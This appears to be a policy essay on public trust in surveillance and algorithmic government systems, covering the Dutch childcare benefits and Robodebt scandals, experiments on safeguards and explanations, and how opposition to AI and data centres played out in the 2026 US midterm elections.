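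The study covers only 32 months, so one unusual month can change the trend a lot. Views of the article on Hamas, for example, rose sharply during the fighting in Gaza in November 2012, and Penney had to repeat the analysis without it. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 probably also made more people read about terrorism, in which case some of the fall after June was a return to normal. The data also left out Wikipedia's mobile site, and readers were moving to it from the desktop version at the time. That shift was gradual and affected other articles too, so it can't easily explain a sudden drop in the terrorism-related articles, but it could explain part of the later decline.

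Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker found a similar change in Google searches for 282 terms in 11 countries. After the leaks, people searched less for terms that might get them into trouble with the US government. Two studies with different data make a chilling effect fairly likely, though its size is uncertain. Neither study measured trust, and a person might avoid a search out of fear and still believe the surveillance was justified.

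### Two benefits scandals

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal directly and severely harmed people who had trusted their government. For more than a decade, the tax authority wrongly treated parents as fraudsters. Many had to repay a full year's benefits, often tens of thousands of euros, because of a missing signature or a small unpaid fee. From 2013, the authority used a risk model to help choose which claims to examine, and one factor was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Early estimates were that about 26,000 parents were affected, but the government has since recognised more than 40,000 as victims.

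The families' complaints alone achieved little. The lawyer Eva González Pérez spent years fighting the authority on behalf of parents, and in 2017 the national ombudsman published a critical report on one group of cases. Journalists at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws and two persistent members of parliament then obtained internal documents. A parliamentary committee reported in December 2020 that the state had done the parents "unprecedented injustice", and Mark Rutte's government resigned the next month.

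The scandal's effect on public trust is hard to measure. Two months after Rutte's government resigned, his party won the general election and gained a seat. The share of Dutch people who trusted the lower house of parliament fell from about half in 2020 to about a quarter in 2022, according to Statistics Netherlands. But the 2020 figure was unusually high because people had rallied behind their leaders early in the pandemic. Forming a new government after the election also took a record 299 days, and energy prices rose steeply in 2022. The scandal may well have contributed to the fall, but a national trend can't show how much.

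Australia's Robodebt scheme harmed about ten times as many people with much simpler technology. From 2015 to 2019, it spread welfare recipients' annual income from tax records evenly over the year and compared the result with what they had reported earning each fortnight. Someone who earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other half, would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight. The scheme would treat that person's honest claims as false and demand money back. Recipients had to prove that they didn't owe it, sometimes with payslips from years before.

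Under Robodebt, the Australian government unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people. Benefit recipients collected each other's stories online under the name #NotMyDebt, and journalists reported them. In 2017 the ombudsman criticised the scheme, and a member of the tribunal that hears benefit appeals found debts based on income averaging to be unlawful. But the tribunal didn't publish its decisions, and the government continued the scheme without appealing against them. It conceded the point only in November 2019, in a Federal Court case brought by Deanna Amato with help from legal aid lawyers. In 2023 a royal commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

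National polls measure this kind of damage poorly. Robodebt's victims were less than 2 percent of Australia's population. If all of them had stopped trusting the government and nobody else had changed their mind, national trust would have fallen by less than 2 percentage points, which is within the margin of error of most surveys. The Dutch parents were a much smaller share of their country's population. A scandal has a large effect on national trust only if people who weren't harmed hear about it and see it as evidence about the government as a whole.

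The evidence that exposing abuse lowers trust is therefore moderate. The Chinese experiment shows that information about abuse can lower trust, and the Snowden studies suggest that it can change behaviour, but the size of the effect outside an experiment is unclear. In both benefits scandals, officials acted wrongly for years before most people heard about it, so polls would not have revealed the wrongdoing during that time.

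### Do safeguards earn trust or only reassure?

Who operates a system has a large effect on whether people accept it, at least in what they tell researchers. Kostka and colleagues asked about facial recognition under different operators:

| Operator | China | Britain | Germany | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central government | 60% | 47% | 37% | 35% |
| Private company | 17% | 20% | 15% | 30% |
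| Public–private partnership | 53% | 51% | 58% | 48% |

In Germany, acceptance was 43 percentage points higher for a partnership between government and a company than for a company alone. Kostka and colleagues point out that private companies supply almost all government surveillance technology, so many of the systems that people rejected when they were labeled "government" would also involve a company, like the partnerships they accepted. As in RAND's survey, the word "partnership" may simply have suggested shared power.

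Randomised experiments have tested safeguards more directly. In *Governing Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), Ari Ezra Waldman and Kirsten Martin showed people descriptions of automated public decisions that varied in importance, accuracy and human involvement. People saw the decisions as more legitimate when a human was involved, especially in serious matters such as parole and policing, but this was true even when the system was likely to make significant errors.

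Explanations can also raise trust. Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen's *Explaining Why the Computer Says No* (2023) tested two kinds of transparency in two cases, a refused visa and a suspected welfare fraud. Explaining a decision raised trust more than making the algorithm available for inspection, though the results differed between the cases. This makes sense, because most people find an explanation easier to understand than an algorithm.

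People may not check whether the reason they are given is a good one. In a 1978 experiment, Ellen Langer and colleagues asked people queuing for a photocopier to let someone go ahead of them to copy five pages. Without a reason, 60 percent agreed. With a real reason, that the person was in a rush, 94 percent did. With an empty one, "because I have to make copies", 93 percent agreed. When the request was for 20 pages, the empty reason made no difference (24 percent agreed either way), while the real one raised agreement to 42 percent. People seem to examine a reason more carefully when more is at stake. A laboratory study by Malin Eiband and colleagues (2019) found that meaningless explanations from a nutrition app produced about as much trust as real ones, but it had only 30 participants and the stakes were low.

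A safeguard that earns trust should raise it more for a good system than for a bad one. Suppose that 40 percent of people trust an unreviewed benefits system, whether or not it is accurate. If a promise of human review raises trust to 55 percent in both cases, it has only reassured people. If trust rises to 60 percent for the accurate system and falls to 35 percent for the inaccurate one, the review has helped people tell them apart. An experiment to test whether a safeguard earns trust therefore has to vary the quality of the system as well as the safeguard.

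Experiments on whether explanations help people spot an AI system's mistakes have had discouraging results. Gagan Bansal and colleagues (2021) had people answer questions with advice from an AI system that was sometimes wrong. Explanations made people more likely to accept the advice, whether it was right or wrong. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) asked people to estimate apartment prices with the help of a model. Those who could see how the model worked were worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to absorb. These participants were using the systems themselves, while a citizen who reads one sentence about a safeguard has much less evidence to judge it by.

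Human review has a similar problem in practice. In 2022, Ben Green examined 41 government policies that called for human oversight of algorithms and concluded that people generally can't do what the policies expect of them. Reviewers often accept an algorithm's bad advice and overrule its good advice. A policy that relies on them can make a faulty system look safe, and can let the agency blame the reviewer when the system fails. So experiments provide good evidence that safeguards raise trust, at least in hypothetical cases, but there is much less evidence that they raise it only where it is deserved.

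Independent oversight could do better if the overseer sometimes publicly refuses approval. Suppose half of all government AI systems are sound, and a careful auditor approves 95 percent of the sound ones and 10 percent of the unsound ones. A system this auditor approves has a 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.10) ≈ 90 percent chance of being sound. If another auditor approves 95 percent of both kinds, the chance is still 50 percent, so its approval provides no information about soundness. To tell the two auditors' approvals apart, the public would need to know how often each auditor refuses approval and whether the systems it approved later turned out to be sound.

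## Whether public distrust restrains concentrated power

Distrust restrains powerful people only if it makes them lose something they need, such as votes, permission to build, customers or staff. Someone who tells a pollster that they distrust AI companies but does nothing else has very little effect on those companies. The US midterm elections of 3 November 2026 gave Americans a chance to act on their distrust, because many candidates campaigned on AI and dozens of towns voted directly on data centres.

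### What Americans wanted before the vote

Most Americans wanted more regulation of AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026) reports that in February and March, 65 percent of adult citizens, including 53 percent of Republicans, thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. In October, 76 percent gave that answer in a University of Southern California survey of 2,980 people, *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (2026), as did 73 percent of those who used AI every day. The surveys had different samples, so some of the 11-point difference may not reflect a change in opinion.

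Data centres were unpopular too. In the Annenberg survey, 49 percent of people opposed new ones in their area and 21 percent supported them. In May, Gallup found that seven in ten Americans were opposed, including 48 percent of all Americans who were strongly opposed (Jones, 2026, *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*). Opposition may have grown between the two surveys, but 30 percent of Annenberg's respondents chose a neutral answer, which could also explain part of the gap. In an October poll in Ohio, 71 percent favoured a temporary ban on building data centres (cited in Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*).

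Fewer polls asked about the companies' political influence. For *Americans are Concerned by AI, But Still Use It* (2026), the progressive polling project Navigator Research let people pick up to three industries with too much influence over US politics. Of those polled, 34 percent picked technology and AI companies, and 40 percent picked oil and gas, the top answer. In battleground districts, 65 percent agreed with a statement that called AI chief executives "part of a corrupt elite". The statement also accused them of selling addictive products and manipulating politics, so people could have agreed for several reasons.

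### What the industry and its opponents spent

Super PACs are groups that can spend unlimited money on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Those focused on AI spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to figures cited in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Most of the money came from two rival networks. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Its largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic.

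Much of the money on both sides therefore came from people and companies with a stake in frontier AI. Voters who distrusted the whole industry had no backer of similar size. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic barred a non-profit linked to Public First from spending Anthropic's millions on elections, though Dario Amodei personally gave Public First $1 million.

The networks' biggest fight was a Democratic primary in New York. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written the state's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores still lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Both leading candidates supported regulation, so the result doesn't show that voters rejected it.

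By late October, only 5 percent of the super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election. Campaign-finance observers told Sledge that the groups had realised how unpopular AI had become. If so, distrust changed the industry's behaviour before election day. But groups can also gain influence by spending on candidates who are certain to win. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, describes how the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC spent on safe seats to reward loyalty and improve its win rate. It won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones.

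Leading the Future took one large risk, spending $4.8 million on the Republican senator Darline Graham in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". Most Republicans whom either AI network backed in the closest races also lost, but Republicans did badly in general that year, so their defeats don't show that voters were punishing the donors.

### Towns that refused data centres

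Local votes provide the clearest evidence that public opposition changed decisions. *Data Center Doldrums*, by the pollster Lundry (2026), counts 47 local measures in ten states. The side favouring restrictions won 46 of them, usually by a wide margin. The election website Ballotpedia uses a narrower count, in which that side won 40 of 41.

In Ashville, Ohio, about 80 percent of voters rejected the village's deal with a company that wanted to build two data centres and a gas plant. In Wilmington, Ohio, residents petitioned to force a vote on the city council's rezoning of about 546 acres for data centres. They overturned it by a similar margin, although the developer's deal had reportedly collapsed months earlier. Ten of the 47 votes were only advisory.

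A town that refuses a data centre does little to restrain a company that can build elsewhere. When Stockton University polled New Jersey voters, they split evenly on data centres nationally, 40 percent to 40 percent, but 52 percent opposed them in the state and 65 percent in their own town. Some people evidently object mainly to the location. If local bans became common enough to make new sites scarce, they could slow the growth of AI. But the companies that already own most of the world's AI compute would also face less new competition, which could leave control over AI more concentrated.

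Most voters probably weren't thinking about concentrated power. In a national survey by the polling firm TrueDot, which OpenAI paid for, the most common worry about data centres was higher electricity bills, at 23 percent, while 15 percent named harms from AI. But some of the anger was about who gets to decide. In the same survey, 28 percent said that "politicians aren't listening" had affected their vote, more than the 23 percent who cited the data centres themselves.

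Voters were less enthusiastic about rules for future decisions than about restrictions on specific projects. Harwood, North Dakota, was the only place where the side favouring restrictions lost. About three quarters of the 430 voters there rejected a rule requiring a public hearing and an outside review before large industrial projects could be approved. Support for restrictions averaged 51 percent across the five measures that set up procedures of this kind and 79 percent across the six votes on specific projects. The procedural measures didn't mention data centres, which may explain part of the difference. Still, a procedure can check many more decisions than a vote against a single building.

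### Whether AI decided votes for Congress

Polls gave wildly different answers about how much AI mattered in the national election:

| Poll | What it measured | Share of voters |
|---|---|---|
| NBC News exit poll | AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor | 56% |
| AP Voter Poll | AI data centres were "crucial" | About 25% |
| TrueDot, late October | Data centres were the most important issue | 3% |
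| Cygnal, after the election | AI was what drove their vote | 1% |

The first three figures are from Lundry, and the last is from Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*. Much of the disagreement comes from how the questions were asked. TrueDot randomly split its 1,952 respondents into two halves. It asked the first half how much candidates' positions on data centres had influenced their vote, and 57 percent answered "a lot" or "some". It asked the second half whether those positions had influenced them at all, and asked "how much" only if they said yes. Of everyone in the second half, 33 percent said data centres had influenced them.

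With about 976 people in each half, the margin of error for the difference is roughly 4 points, so chance can't explain a 24-point gap. OpenAI's interest in a low figure can't explain it either, since both halves took the same survey. People readily agree that an issue mattered if the question is worded as if it did.

Other issues mattered more. In the NBC poll, 90 percent called government corruption a crucial or major factor, and 89 percent said the same of the cost of living. *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (Hartig, 2026) reports that 84 percent of registered voters considered the economy very important to their vote. *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical* (Boudreau, 2026) reports that 16 percent of Americans named AI as a policy priority in September, more than double the share in December.

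Party loyalty also limited the effect. In the CBS exit poll, 62 percent of Republicans opposed a data centre in their community, but CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that Republicans still voted overwhelmingly for their own party. A Republican official could therefore ignore these voters' opposition to data centres and still keep most of their votes.

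Some candidates who campaigned against data centres won. Sherrod Brown took a Senate seat in Ohio after calling his opponent "the face of data centers", and Gina Hinojosa beat Texas governor Greg Abbott after promising to halt new approvals. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) reports that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost when it was published were AI "boosters" on its rating scale. Without the share of boosters among Republicans who won, this doesn't show whether supporting AI hurt candidates, because boosters may have been just as common among the winners.

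However, Democrats who featured data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than those who didn't, according to Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026). Reason suggests that Republicans had also turned against data centres, which made it hard for Democrats to stand out. The campaigns that chose this message may also have been in harder races. PBS News' *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections* (2026) reports that Democrats won control of Congress when most voters seemed exhausted by President Trump. AI as an issue probably helped some of them, but this evidence can't show that it decided any particular race.

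### From votes to laws

Politicians can respond to public opinion before an election as well as after it. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, told a Newsweek webinar that Abbott and Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, had both become more sceptical of data centres as the vote approached. Shapiro won and Abbott lost. Mamo took their growing scepticism as a sign of public pressure, but he hadn't seen either governor's private polls.

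The federal response has been weaker. In September, Trump met AI executives at the White House and said they had signed a "constitution" to police themselves, according to ABC News. Such a promise doesn't let anyone outside the companies inspect a model or stop its release.

The new Congress doesn't meet until January 2027, so nobody can yet credit the election with a federal law. The states may act sooner. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reports that Democrats with hard-line positions on data centres won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia. But stopping all new data centres in a state would not give its governor any say over how companies use their existing models.

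### Customers and employees

Customers can punish a company by leaving, and this has sometimes won small concessions. In January 2021, WhatsApp told its users to accept new terms about sharing data with its owner, Facebook. Millions of people downloaded the rival apps Signal and Telegram. WhatsApp postponed its deadline by three months and later dropped a plan to limit the accounts of people who refused, but it kept the new terms.

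There is little sign of a similar exodus from AI. In December 2025, 49 percent of Americans told Navigator that they used AI at least once a week. By September 2026, a majority said they used it at least once a day, although their opinion of it had become much worse. Many people need AI for work or distrust the other companies just as much. People also cannot leave a government system.

Employees have more leverage when they are hard to replace. In 2018, more than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. In response, Google decided not to renew its contract and promised not to build AI for weapons. But Palantir took on work for the programme, so the military still got the technology. Google dropped its promise in 2025.

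### Nobody to delegate to

People who want AI companies restrained usually depend on others to do it, and many distrust everyone who could. In the University of Southern California survey, 71 percent didn't trust big technology companies at all to act in society's interest on data centres, and 59 percent said the same of the national government.

Yet 76 percent of the same sample wanted the government to do more about AI. Since 76 and 59 add up to 135, at least 35 percent of the sample held both opinions. Holding both can be reasonable. In *Regulation and Distrust* (2010), the economists Philippe Aghion, Yann Algan, Pierre Cahuc and Andrei Shleifer found that people in low-trust countries want more government regulation even when they know the government is corrupt. They may expect unregulated companies to be worse.

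Distrust of both parties makes it harder to turn this demand into votes. Annenberg asked whether Kamala Harris would have handled eight issues better or worse than Trump. On AI regulation, 24 percent answered "about the same", the highest share for any issue. Politicians have little to fear from voters who expect the other party to do no better. The political scientist Matt Levendusky, who helps lead the Annenberg research, sees an opportunity for whichever party can convince people it has the right approach.

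That opportunity may not last. Long and Blaeser (2026) report in *Democrats drive voter opposition to data centers, POLITICO Poll finds* that a July poll found attitudes to data centres had become more partisan within six months. If AI becomes an ordinary party dispute, people's confidence in a regulator will depend even more on who is president, and each new administration will have supporters who want to undo the last one's rules.

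Distrust can also weaken the regulator. Voters who think an agency is incompetent may object to giving it a larger budget or the power to inspect secret models. Without money and access it will perform badly, which then seems to confirm their opinion. AI companies could encourage this distrust by arguing that officials don't understand the technology. The polls don't show whether this has happened with AI, because respondents were asked whether the government should do more, not whether they would pay for a new agency or trust it with a company's secrets.

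### Should people trust more?

The philosopher Onora O'Neill thinks raising trust is the wrong aim. In *A Question of Trust*, her 2002 BBC Reith Lectures, and in later talks, she argued that people should trust those who deserve it and refuse to trust those who don't. In her view, institutions should be trustworthy and give people evidence they can use to judge them. Publishing a lot of information doesn't help if nobody can check it.

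The record of surveillance and benefits systems supports O'Neill's view. Most people in Kostka's Chinese survey approved of social credit systems, though few of those living under a government pilot knew about it. More trust in the Australian government would have made Robodebt easier to continue. But her aim is hard to achieve because people seldom have good evidence. CBS News' *More oppose than favor data centers in their area* (2026) reports that few Americans say they know a lot about data centres, which are much easier to observe than a model's hidden loyalties. Most people would have to rely on auditors, journalists or courts, and then judge whether those deserve trust.

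The political scientist Pippa Norris's *In Praise of Skepticism* (2022) uses surveys from many countries to argue that trust can be too high as well as too low. She defends sceptics, who check an institution's record before deciding whether to trust it, and distinguishes them from cynics, who distrust it whatever its record. She argues that people judge more accurately in open societies, where they can get reliable information about how institutions perform.

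The local votes look partly like scepticism, because people of both parties rejected particular projects whose costs they expected to bear. The swings in trust after the 2024 presidential election look more like partisanship, since many people changed their minds before the new government had done anything. Even with a free press, people can't judge a programme that officials keep secret. To tell sceptics from cynics, a pollster would have to test whether distrust falls when an institution improves, but the polls on AI companies haven't done that.

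Other researchers worry that low trust makes a country harder to govern. In *Why Trust Matters* (2005), Marc Hetherington argued that falling trust had reduced Americans' support for government programmes that involved making sacrifices for other people. Thomas Bollyky and colleagues compared 177 countries in a 2022 study in *The Lancet* and found that those with more trust in government had fewer COVID-19 infections, though this can't prove that trust was the cause. An AI emergency could require similar cooperation, for example if officials asked hospitals and banks to disconnect their computers during a cyberattack.

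This is a good reason to want a trusted regulator in place before an emergency, but a poor one for persuading people to trust the regulator they already have. Americans' distrust has so far come with demand for more regulation, so it hasn't made AI ungovernable. A publicity campaign could raise trust in a bad agency as easily as in a good one. A new regulator would do better to start with a task whose results people can see, such as investigating AI accidents and publishing its findings even when they embarrass the government.
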